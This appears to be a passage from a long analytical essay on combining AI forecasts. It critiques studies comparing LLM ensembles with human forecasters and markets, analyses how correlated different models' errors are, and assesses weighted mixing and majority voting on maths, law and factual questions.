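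Strictly, someone who always said 50% would have failed the test on these 31 questions. Passing requires enough data to rule out a difference of 0.081, which would take a few hundred questions if the true difference were 0.06. But FutureSearch is right about the size of the bounds, which the paper itself calls "quite wide". By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from the models being 0.07 better than the people to being 0.09 worse. For comparison, Alur and colleagues report a ForecastBench score of 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.145 for the public's median, a gap of 0.034. The test treated the two crowds' scores as unrelated, but both crowds answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably have narrowed the interval.

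FutureSearch also complained that nine of the twelve models couldn't search the web, so the median would usually miss recent news. Schoenegger and colleagues deliberately left out a retrieval system to isolate the effect of combining forecasts. The search tools of 2023 might not have helped much anyway, since GPT-4 did no better with Bing than without it, and Coral, which could search, came last.

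### Showing a model the human forecast

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast every question three times. After each forecast, they showed the model the median human forecast and let it revise its answer. These medians were more accurate than those in the main comparison because the researchers collected them later.

| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
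|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the human median | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing it | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

According to the paper, giving the two models the human median forecast improved their scores by 17% and 28%, but simply averaging that median with each model's first forecast worked better. Both models moved further toward the median when they had started further from it. Moving halfway every time would have produced the simple average, so the models' own adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse than the average.

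The paper reports that the plain average's advantage was significant for both GPT-4 (p = 0.011) and Claude 2 (p = 0.001). These tests treat each model's 93 forecasts as independent, although they are three runs on each of 31 questions. If the three runs on a question were near copies, the p-values would be about 0.15 and 0.05. The paper also doesn't give the score of the later human median alone, so we can't tell whether adding either model to it helped.

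### Fifteen models that did worse than a coin

Douven tested a larger and newer group of models in July 2026. It included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and five small models that can run on an ordinary computer. The questions came from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. None of the models could search, and each answered once per question.

The main results use 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, later than every model's training cutoff:

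| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 forecasts | 0.343 |
| Mean of the 15 forecasts | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The mean forecast was much worse than always saying 50%. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the mean was higher for the first in 49.8% of pairs, no better than guessing. Adding more runs or more models of this kind could hardly have helped, because the error came from what the models had in common.

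Logistic regression did better by learning a different weight for each model. It calculates:

combined forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is one model's forecast. Douven fitted the constant b and the weights w on 160 older questions by minimizing log loss plus a small penalty for large weights, then applied them unchanged to the 94 new questions.

Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, which means that a higher forecast from those models lowered the combined forecast. A negative weight can make sense. Suppose models A and B both overestimate the probability of anything in the news, and B's forecasts depend on little else. B's forecast then indicates how much of A's comes from that shared bias. With b at zero and invented weights of 3 for A and −3 for B, forecasts of 0.80 and 0.60 combine to give 0.65. If B's forecast is 0.30 instead, the combined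 forecast rises to 0.82, because less of A's forecast can come from the bias.

### Did the weights follow diversity?

The fitted weights improved the forecasts mostly by making them less confident. This is a simpler explanation than Douven's, which is that the weights exploited differences in the models' errors. Replacing the mean with a constant 50%, which ignores all fifteen models, would have improved the score from 0.313 to 0.250. That is seven eighths of the improvement from the regression, which reached 0.241.

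Another of Douven's results points the same way. An automatic search for a simple formula that imitates the neural network found one that uses only two models:

combined forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Gemini Pro − Claude Haiku)))

This formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as good as the regression. Because the two forecasts can differ by at most 1, its output always stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so it avoids confident mistakes whatever the forecasts are. The data behind the formula also included up to 48 of the 94 questions, so the test was not fully independent.

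Lower confidence can't explain everything, though, because pulling every forecast towards 50% leaves their order unchanged, and the regression ordered events better than the mean did. In 63% of pairs made up of one event that happened and one that didn't, it gave the higher forecast to the one that happened. With 94 questions, luck alone would typically move that figure by about 6 percentage points, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the weights extracted some real information.

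To find out what the weights depended on, Douven measured how strongly each model's squared errors correlated with those of the other fourteen. Models whose errors correlated less with the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative (rank correlation 0.48). Weight was barely correlated with accuracy (−0.08). Douven concludes that the regression favors models with independent errors over accurate ones.

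But fifteen models are too few to establish this. A rank correlation of 0.48 among fifteen models has a p-value of about 0.07, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.80. The interval for accuracy runs from about −0.57 to 0.46, so the two overlap widely. The models also aren't fifteen independent cases, since three came from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and four from Google. A model can also have unusual errors simply because its answers are noisy, and that noise would make it less useful.

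Negative weights are also common when a regression has many similar inputs and little data. If two models nearly always agree, a large positive weight on one and a large negative weight on the other fit the training questions almost as well as two moderate weights, and which pair the regression produces can depend on chance. Douven acknowledges that the weights might change with different training questions.

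### What the models remembered

Another problem is that some models may have learned the answers to the 160 older questions in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff, and 44% of those that resolved later. GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 51%. The regression may therefore partly reflect which models had learned the answers, which doesn't help predict future events. Douven treats this as a handicap that the regression overcame.

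Leakage also made the large commercial models look much better than the small ones. On the original 208 questions, which include the older ones, the mean of the ten commercial models scored 0.254 and the mean of the five small models scored 0.345, which is 36% worse. On the 94 later questions, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, so the small models were 9% worse.

Douven takes this as a sign that much of the leading models' apparent skill came from knowing the outcomes. But a training cutoff also hides the news leading up to an event, and a model asked about early 2026 with no news since August 2025 has little to reason about. Alur and colleagues found a similar collapse when their own system had no search. On 64 markets still open when it made its forecasts in August 2025, it scored 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it. Douven's results are therefore strong evidence about models without search,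 but a poor guide to systems that have it.

### The market did better at the same date

Manifold's traders were far more accurate than the models. On the 208 questions, the final market price scored 0.098 and the mean of the models 0.266, where lower is better. The traders could follow the news until the markets closed, so Douven also looked up the price on August 1, 2025, to match the models' latest training cutoff. That price scored 0.132, about half the models' score.

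The match is less fair than it appears, because 156 of the 208 questions had already resolved by that date, and their "matched" price is just the last price before the market closed. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.4, because only 27 questions had resolved by its September 2024 cutoff. The market scored 0.204 at that date and GPT-5.4 scored 0.347. Some markets had not yet opened, so Douven used their opening price, usually 50%. Leaving them out changed the results little. The traders' lead is therefore real, but for models with early cutoffs, the market's score was closer to 60% of the models' score than to half.

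### Adding a model's forecast to a market price

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still improve on the market's price, if the two make different mistakes. Alur and colleagues tested this with Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. They looked for the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gave the best Brier score for this mixture:

combined forecast = w × AIA forecast + (1−w) × market price

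They left out each question in turn when fitting the weight used to score it.

| Questions | AIA alone | Market alone | Combined | Weight on AIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the actively traded markets, combining the market price with the AIA Forecaster's forecast beat using either alone. The combination improved the score by about 0.005 over the price alone, slightly more than Bridgewater gained on ForecastBench by averaging ten runs instead of using one.

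A weighted version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity shows where the gain came from:

score of mixture = w × AIA score + (1−w) × market score − w(1−w) × D

Here D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The published scores imply that D was about 0.044, so the AIA Forecaster and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. Two runs of Bridgewater's system typically differed by about 10 points on ForecastBench. The same formula gives a score of about 0.107 for an equally weighted average of the forecast and the market price, so fitting the weight made little difference to the score.

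The 95% confidence interval for the weight on the AIA Forecaster is 0.12 to 0.47. It may be too narrow, because the 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each used at five dates, and the five questions from each market share the same outcome.

On the ForecastBench questions, the mixture did slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster alone, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added no information there. This is probably because the forecast already reflected the price. The comparison uses their best system with the market price in its prompt, which scored 0.075, compared with 0.085 without it. Mixing in the price again would count the same evidence twice. The best weight is also hard to estimate from only 76 questions, and its confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1.

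### A median is not a price

Schoenegger and colleagues' models roughly matched the median forecast in a tournament, while Douven's newer models fell far behind market prices. Douven attributes the different results to the different human benchmarks. A tournament median counts every participant equally, so it barely moves if one of 50 people finds a decisive document. In a market, that person can keep buying until the price reflects the discovery, and people who know nothing about the subject can stay out. Traders can also see the current price and respond to each other, while roughly half of the medians in Schoenegger and colleagues' study came from a stage when participants couldn't yet see the crowd's forecast.

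Time matters as well. Those medians were at most a few days old, but a market price can absorb months of news.

A market price isn't always the harder benchmark, however. On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the public's median scored 0.104, the market price 0.097 and the superforecasters' median 0.074 (lower is better). A system scoring 0.09 would beat the public and the market but lose to the superforecasters. Any claim that models forecast "as well as people" needs to specify which people, and when they made their forecasts.

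Superforecasters also did better than Polymarket, a large real-money market, on the US Senate elections of November 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters led either way. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The 16 races were also far from independent tests, because the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in several close states, and a good night for Democrats improved their scores in all of those states at once.

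### Late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human groups on standard forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines several models, was the most accurate. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

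Good Judgment disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so systems that keep improving are compared with an old human score. The institute adjusts for this statistically but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment had also complained, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), that people were citing a preliminary leaderboard that left out market questions. In April, the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. Cassi's result in July largely answers that complaint.

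Matching superforecasters on those questions doesn't mean beating the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked ForecastBench's results in August and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the market price they were given. With that many forecasters tested, none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

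Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professional team for each season in which the two were compared. A score of zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
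| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A deficit of 0.26 points on a yes/no question is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.700 instead of 0.702. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though that p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the people. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The professionals averaged about 22.6 points and the highest-placed bot scored 20.5, but the ten-bot team finished only 1.25 points behind the professionals' team. The bots may have made more varied mistakes than the professionals, or each bot's forecasts may have had more noise to average out. By summer, only four professionals beat every bot.

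As in spring, larger teams of bots did worse. The combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, about the same as the ten best bots had scored two years earlier.

Results from other contests also suggest that the gap has closed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20 and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such bots. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that specialized systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems and expects the general models to match top humans by the end of the year.

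## How alike the errors of different models are

When all runs of one model share an error, the usual remedy is to add a different model, as Cassi's leading system does. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they may not, because their developers train them on much of the same public text.

### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how alike the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were. All three models are now well out of date. They answered 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question's title and background, couldn't search, and had to reply with only a number. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0) and calculated how strongly the models' errors correlated across questions.

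| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 |
| Average error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 |
| Error correlation with GPT-4o | – | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Error correlation with Claude Sonnet | 0.82 | – | 0.74 |

The three correlations average 0.77. Leakage doesn't explain this, because the average is 0.78 without the 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right.

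With a correlation of 0.77, the effective number of forecasters is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. The paper gives 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of such models grows. Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise" and that consulting all three is barely better than consulting one.

### Every forecaster shares the outcome

That conclusion is too strong. Part of an error measured against the outcome is the forecaster's own mistake, which is the forecast's distance from q (the event's probability given everything a forecaster could find out). The rest is chance, which is the same for everyone who forecasts that question. If an event with a 20% chance happens, every sensible forecaster will be about 0.80 too low, however differently they reasoned.

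Let C be the variance that chance contributes over a set of questions, v the variance of each forecaster's mistakes, and c the covariance between two forecasters' mistakes. The correlation between their errors is:

(C + c) / (C + v)

Suppose C is 0.15, v is 0.02 and the two forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, so c is zero. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.15 / 0.17, or 0.88. By the usual formula, three such forecasters count as only 1.1 independent ones, although averaging them removes two thirds of the error that any forecaster could have avoided. The correlation also rises as forecasters improve, approaching 1 as v approaches zero, so by this measure two perfect forecasters would look like copies of each other.

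The Metaculus community's combined forecast gives a rough idea of how much chance contributed to Spiro's 0.77. It scored 0.084 on the same questions, so unless the community was lucky, chance accounts for at most about that much. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163 and an average covariance of about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from both leaves a correlation of about 0.52. The correlation between the models' mistakes was probably between 0.52 and 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 independent forecasters.

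Even the 0.52 partly reflects missing information, not just poor reasoning. The community could follow the news, while the models had only the question and what they had learned in training. If all three models missed the same announcement, that counts as a shared error, but a search might have corrected it.

In another respect, the correlation understates how alike the models were, because it ignores any error that is the same on every question. All three models' forecasts leaned towards "yes", so averaging them would still give forecasts about 0.11 too high on average.

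Spiro doesn't report a score for the average of the three forecasts, but the published figures give one of about 0.150, compared with 0.175 for a typical model and 0.161 for Claude Sonnet, the best of the three. The improvement over a typical model, about 0.026, is roughly six times what Bridgewater gained from averaging ten runs of o3, though on different questions. The figures also imply that two of these models typically differed by about 28 percentage points on a question, compared with about 6 between two runs of GPT-5.4 in the Polymarket test.

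Some of the gain may come from leakage. If one model has memorized an outcome and the other two haven't, its forecast will differ a lot from theirs and make the average more accurate. Models that answer without reasoning or news may also make unusually erratic forecasts. Still, adding a second or third model clearly helped much more here than you would expect from the phrase "single oracle".

### Are people's errors less alike?

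Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, citing *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). That paper is about averaging estimates of quantities, not probabilities of yes/no events. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), apparently an early version of the same work, used about 31,700 laboratory estimates of things like distances, temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six economic indicators from the Philadelphia survey of economists.

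Neither kind is comparable with Spiro's errors. The distance between two cities is fixed, so people's errors in estimating it don't reflect any chance in the outcome and can easily have a low correlation. Economic forecasts do contain shared surprises, but on a different scale from yes/no outcomes. Those surprises can make economists' errors look at least as alike as the models'. The results in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* suggest that the survey's panels of about 35 economists were worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.8.

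A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, but Spiro collected only the community's combined forecast. People's errors on those questions would probably also have a correlation well above 0.3. For example, if chance contributed 0.07 to a typical person's error variance of 0.12, people's errors would have a correlation of 0.58 even if their mistakes were unrelated.

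Spiro also argues that the models inherited their biases from people. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the community's average error in five subject areas followed a similar pattern to the models' (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, for example, both were about 0.25 too high.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only five subject areas, and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.053). It also has the same problem with chance, because most of the questions used to measure the models' pattern were also used to measure the community's. Only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology, and if unusually few of those 16 events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology. The resemblance disappeared for questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release.

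### A better measure

To decide whether to add a model, it is more useful to know how far its forecasts are from the first model's and how much worse it scores. With equal weights, the formula for mixing the AIA Forecaster with the market price becomes:

score of the average = average of the two scores − D/4

D is again the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The average of the two forecasts beats the better forecaster whenever D is more than twice the gap between the forecasters' scores. Both scores use the same outcomes, so chance in those outcomes cannot distort the comparison.

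In Spiro's data, the Brier scores of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ by 0.021, so averaging the two improves on Claude Sonnet alone only if D exceeds 0.042. D was about 0.087, so the average would have scored better, even though the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.74.

The identity also shows when adding a second model helps more than rerunning the first. Two runs of one model have the same expected score, so averaging them always helps, but only by a quarter of their small D. Adding a different model helps more if the D between the two models exceeds the D between two runs by more than twice the gap in the models' scores. Runs of GPT-5.4 typically differed by 6 percentage points, so a model that scored 0.005 worse would help more than a rerun only if its forecasts typically differed from GPT-5.4's by more than about 12 points. This test requires repeated runs of each model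 on the same questions, which Spiro's experiment doesn't provide.

The best approach for anyone who still wants a correlation is to measure errors against a good estimate of q, such as the market price or the superforecasters' median at the time of the forecast, instead of the outcome. Suppose the estimate's errors have a variance of 0.005 and are unrelated to the forecasters' mistakes. In the earlier example with unrelated mistakes, the measured correlation would be 0.005 / 0.025, or 0.20, which is much closer to the true value of zero than the 0.88 measured against the outcome.

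### Choosing the same wrong answer

Exam questions avoid the problem of chance, because the right answer is already settled. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how several hundred models answered two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

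| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

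More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. A shared developer added only two percentage points. On HuggingFace, which lists open models, a shared developer added about seven points and a shared base architecture about eight, more than the five points added by raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation.

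But random guessing is a weak baseline. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so people who answer independently often choose the same one. Two people who erred independently would agree 59% of the time if three quarters of wrong answers went to the most tempting option and the rest were split evenly between the other two. That is almost the same rate as for the models on Helm. Kim and colleagues have no human answers to compare with, so their 60% doesn't show that models are more alike than people.

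The test questions could also partly explain why more accurate models make more similar errors. Good models mostly fail on hard questions, which may have especially tempting wrong options. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer.

In their third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with human ratings. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, but the shared outcome is again a problem. If the human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model would appear too generous about it, which would raise the correlation.

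The results support choosing models from different developers, especially among open models, but they suggest that this helps less as models improve. They can't be used to calculate how much mixing forecasts would help, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A more recent test shows that shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without access to search. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the questions right, and a majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3%.

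The models were right 75% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Turkmen and colleagues' saturation formula matches the vote's actual error rate if the correlation between hidden scores is about 0.43, which is within the range they found between model families on medical questions. However, the formula assumes true-or-false questions and equally accurate voters.

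Majority voting was about ten percentage points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that it "does not help". It fell short of Gemini 3.1 Pro partly because it gave the same weight to Command R, which was right only 58% of the time. A vote among the four strongest models, which were right on 86–91% of the questions, would have been a better test of mixing models.

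At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore not evidence for the researchers' inference that the group "knows" nearly every answer but can't agree on it.

The wrong answers themselves are better evidence of shared mistakes. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because a question that only one model misses could count as full agreement. Models of similar ability also resembled each other more than models from the same developer did. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

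Any mixture of models would have failed on some of the hardest questions. Two were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. In one question, an answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Supplying the missing documents and correcting the questions would help more on these questions than adding a sixteenth model.

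### When two weaker models beat a stronger one

The strongest evidence for mixing seems to come from Peng and colleagues, who tested pairs of weaker forecasters and found that the best pair often matched or beat the most accurate forecaster in its group. They used the same test questions to decide which pairs were eligible, to find the best pair, and to identify the most accurate forecaster, so luck probably helped both the best pairs and the forecasters they were compared with.

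The results for all 1,121 pairs are more informative:

| Way of combining | Groups with a winning pair | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest forecaster | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Plain average | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |

The average of a randomly chosen pair would have had only a 6% chance of matching the strongest forecaster. But the plain average did at least as well as both members of the pair in two thirds of cases. This is good evidence for mixing, because it doesn't depend on finding the best pair afterwards or on fitting weights.

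The fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could lower every forecast as well as mix the models' forecasts. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues highlight the clearest gains, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. One of these pairs gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.53 and GPT-4o 0.13. If both models forecast 0.60, the combined forecast is 0.40, and even if both are certain of a "yes", it is only 0.66. Lowering forecasts helps when models lean towards "yes", as Spiro's did, but a user could make the same correction to a single model's forecasts.

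This correction probably explains more of the fitted weights' success than luck does. When Peng and colleagues required at least 4,000 shared questions, which leaves less room for luck, 65 of 97 pairs with fitted weights matched or beat the strongest forecaster, compared with only 12 using a plain average. In all nine of those groups, the best pair's weights again added up to less than 0.80.

The researchers checked whether correcting individual forecasters would work as well. They fitted a two-parameter correction to each weaker forecaster. The best corrected one matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2. However, a group has far more pairs than individual forecasters, so the best pair had more chances to score well by luck. The strongest forecaster was also left uncorrected, and a fairer test would correct it in the same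 way before comparing it with the pairs.

### When the best model wins alone

The venture tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* is the main evidence against mixing models. The models predicted which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way in autumn 2025. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its predicted ranking and the actual one, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74. A combination of the three best models reached about 0.69, and every larger group scored below Gemini.

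The one exception to Gemini's lead was its combination with GPT-5 Mini. The pair scored 0.77, while GPT-5 Mini alone scored 0.71. The improvement was not statistically significant, and this was the best of roughly 170 pairs of models. Still, the two models were similarly accurate and came from different developers, and theory predicts a gain from combining such models.

The three-model combination added GPT-5 to that pair. Most correlations between the GPT-5 models' rankings were between 0.80 and 0.97, so the third model probably contributed little new information, and it reduced Gemini's weight from a half to a third. Combining all the models did worse mainly because their abilities differed so much, with the average model scoring only 0.51.

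The tournament also left little noise for combining the models' rankings to remove, because each model compared every project with every other in both orders, so a project's position already depended on 58 separate judgments. And an average is guaranteed to do at least as well as its typical member on squared error, but not on correlation between rankings.

The rule for two forecasters explains why averaging models beats the best single model in some tests and not in others. With equal weights, the disagreement D must be more than twice the gap in scores. Spiro's three models had similar scores and disagreed a lot, so averaging them should help. In the Colombian test and the venture tournament, the averages included many models with equal weight, even those much less accurate than the best one. If the weights can be chosen freely, D only needs to exceed the gap, because a worse model can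 help if its weight is small enough.

A user also has to identify the best model before the outcomes are known. Mannes and colleagues cite the economist Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. Models' records may be more reliable than economists', but they are imperfect too. When the venture researchers repeated their test with 26 other projects, the models' scores on the two tests had a rank correlation of about 0.54.

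As a compromise, Mannes and colleagues recommend ranking forecasters by past accuracy and averaging only the best three to six. In their data, such a group almost always beat the forecaster with the best past record and often beat the average of everyone. The user only has to know which forecasters are good, not which one is best, and the weakest don't make the average less accurate.

When choosing those few, the correlation between their errors matters as well as their past accuracy. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* explains that the ideal weights favor forecasters who are accurate and whose errors are less correlated with everyone else's. Aitchison and colleagues give this reason for Grok 4's value, and Douven gives it for the weights fitted to fifteen models. But a user has to estimate accuracy and correlation from past questions, and with only a hundred or so, those estimates can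 be badly wrong. A plain average of a few models that have all done well is then safer than weights fitted to their past errors.

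## Repeated sampling for calculations, facts and quantities

Much of repeated sampling's reputation comes from its results in mathematics. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 step-by-step solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this method, which they called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single solution written at temperature zero. PaLM is long out of date, but voting over repeated solutions became a standard technique.

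Voting can take a model from solving a problem 40% of the time to solving it nearly always, if its wrong answers differ from one another. Averaging many forecasts removes run-to-run variance but leaves the model's own mean, so forecasters may not see similar gains.

### When a vote finds the right answer

Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong numbers 10% of the time. A vote over 40 solutions then picks the right answer about 99% of the time. Now suppose the model still gets the problem right 40% of the time, but its wrong answers are all the same number. The right answer then wins the vote only about 10% of the time, so voting is much worse than asking once.

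Wang and colleagues expected arithmetic to resemble the first case. They hypothesized that correct solutions reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to different answers. This is plausible for word problems, where a model can make an error at any of several steps.

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes can't split among several answers. Voting still helps if the model is right more than half the time on most questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some reasoning, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%. But on any question where the model usually gives the wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

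A word problem also contains everything needed to solve it, while a forecast depends on chance and on facts the model may not have. If each of many events has a 30% chance of happening, a model that always answers "no" will be right about 70% of the time, and taking more votes can't improve on that. A majority vote also discards the probability, because 21 "yes" answers out of 40 give the same result as 40 out of 40.

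### Fifty olympiad problems

More recently, *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems attempt 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model could run Python code and made up to eight attempts at each problem, and a weighted vote determined the answer. Over 21 entries with the same settings, the system solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

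Nitarach then tried giving the eight attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt only | 39.3 (average of 21 entries) |
| Five standard, three others | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two each of four prompts | 38 |
| "Small cases first" only | 37 |
| "Work backwards" only | 39 |
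| "Classify the problem, then solve it" only | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more variety made the results worse. The table supports this only weakly, since two of the three mixtures scored slightly above the standard prompt and all three differences are small enough to be luck. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, 38 and 34 on three tries. It is safer to conclude that varied prompts brought no clear gain, perhaps because the alternatives were somewhat worse than the standard prompt. The choice of model mattered far more, as the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved only 31 problems on average with eight attempts per problem.

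The paper also explains the result by claiming that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, which left nothing for varied prompts to improve. Its evidence is 19 estimated correlations, all negative. But the formula used to estimate them always gives −1/(N−1) when N attempts disagree, however the votes were split. That gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, the same values as in the paper. The estimates therefore contain no information about the model's errors.

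Voting also left some correct answers unused. The competition's organizers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 problems at least once in 20 attempts, roughly six more than the average entry solved by voting. Part of the gap comes from the larger number of attempts, but a more common wrong answer probably sometimes outvoted a right one. In mathematics, a program could recover some of those right answers by checking each candidate against the conditions in the problem. Nobody can check a forecast that way before the event, and Bridgewater's supervisor did no better than chance when picking one of ten forecasts.

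### Twenty-five votes on facts and future events

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting on questions where no such check was available. Five open models answered 100 factual questions from the BoolQ benchmark, 100 questions about whether a described situation makes sense, 35 questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. All the questions had two possible answers. Each model answered every question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0.

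The table gives the accuracy of a typical single answer at temperature 1.0, followed by the accuracy of the majority of 25.

| Model | Factual questions | Expert questions | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 27.3% → 28.7% | 52.6% → 53.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% → 79.9% | 10.1% → 11.7% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% → 80.0% | 11.7% → 8.7% | 49.3% → 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% | 49.8% → 50.0% |
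| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 21.4% → 20.2% | 51.8% → 52.1% |

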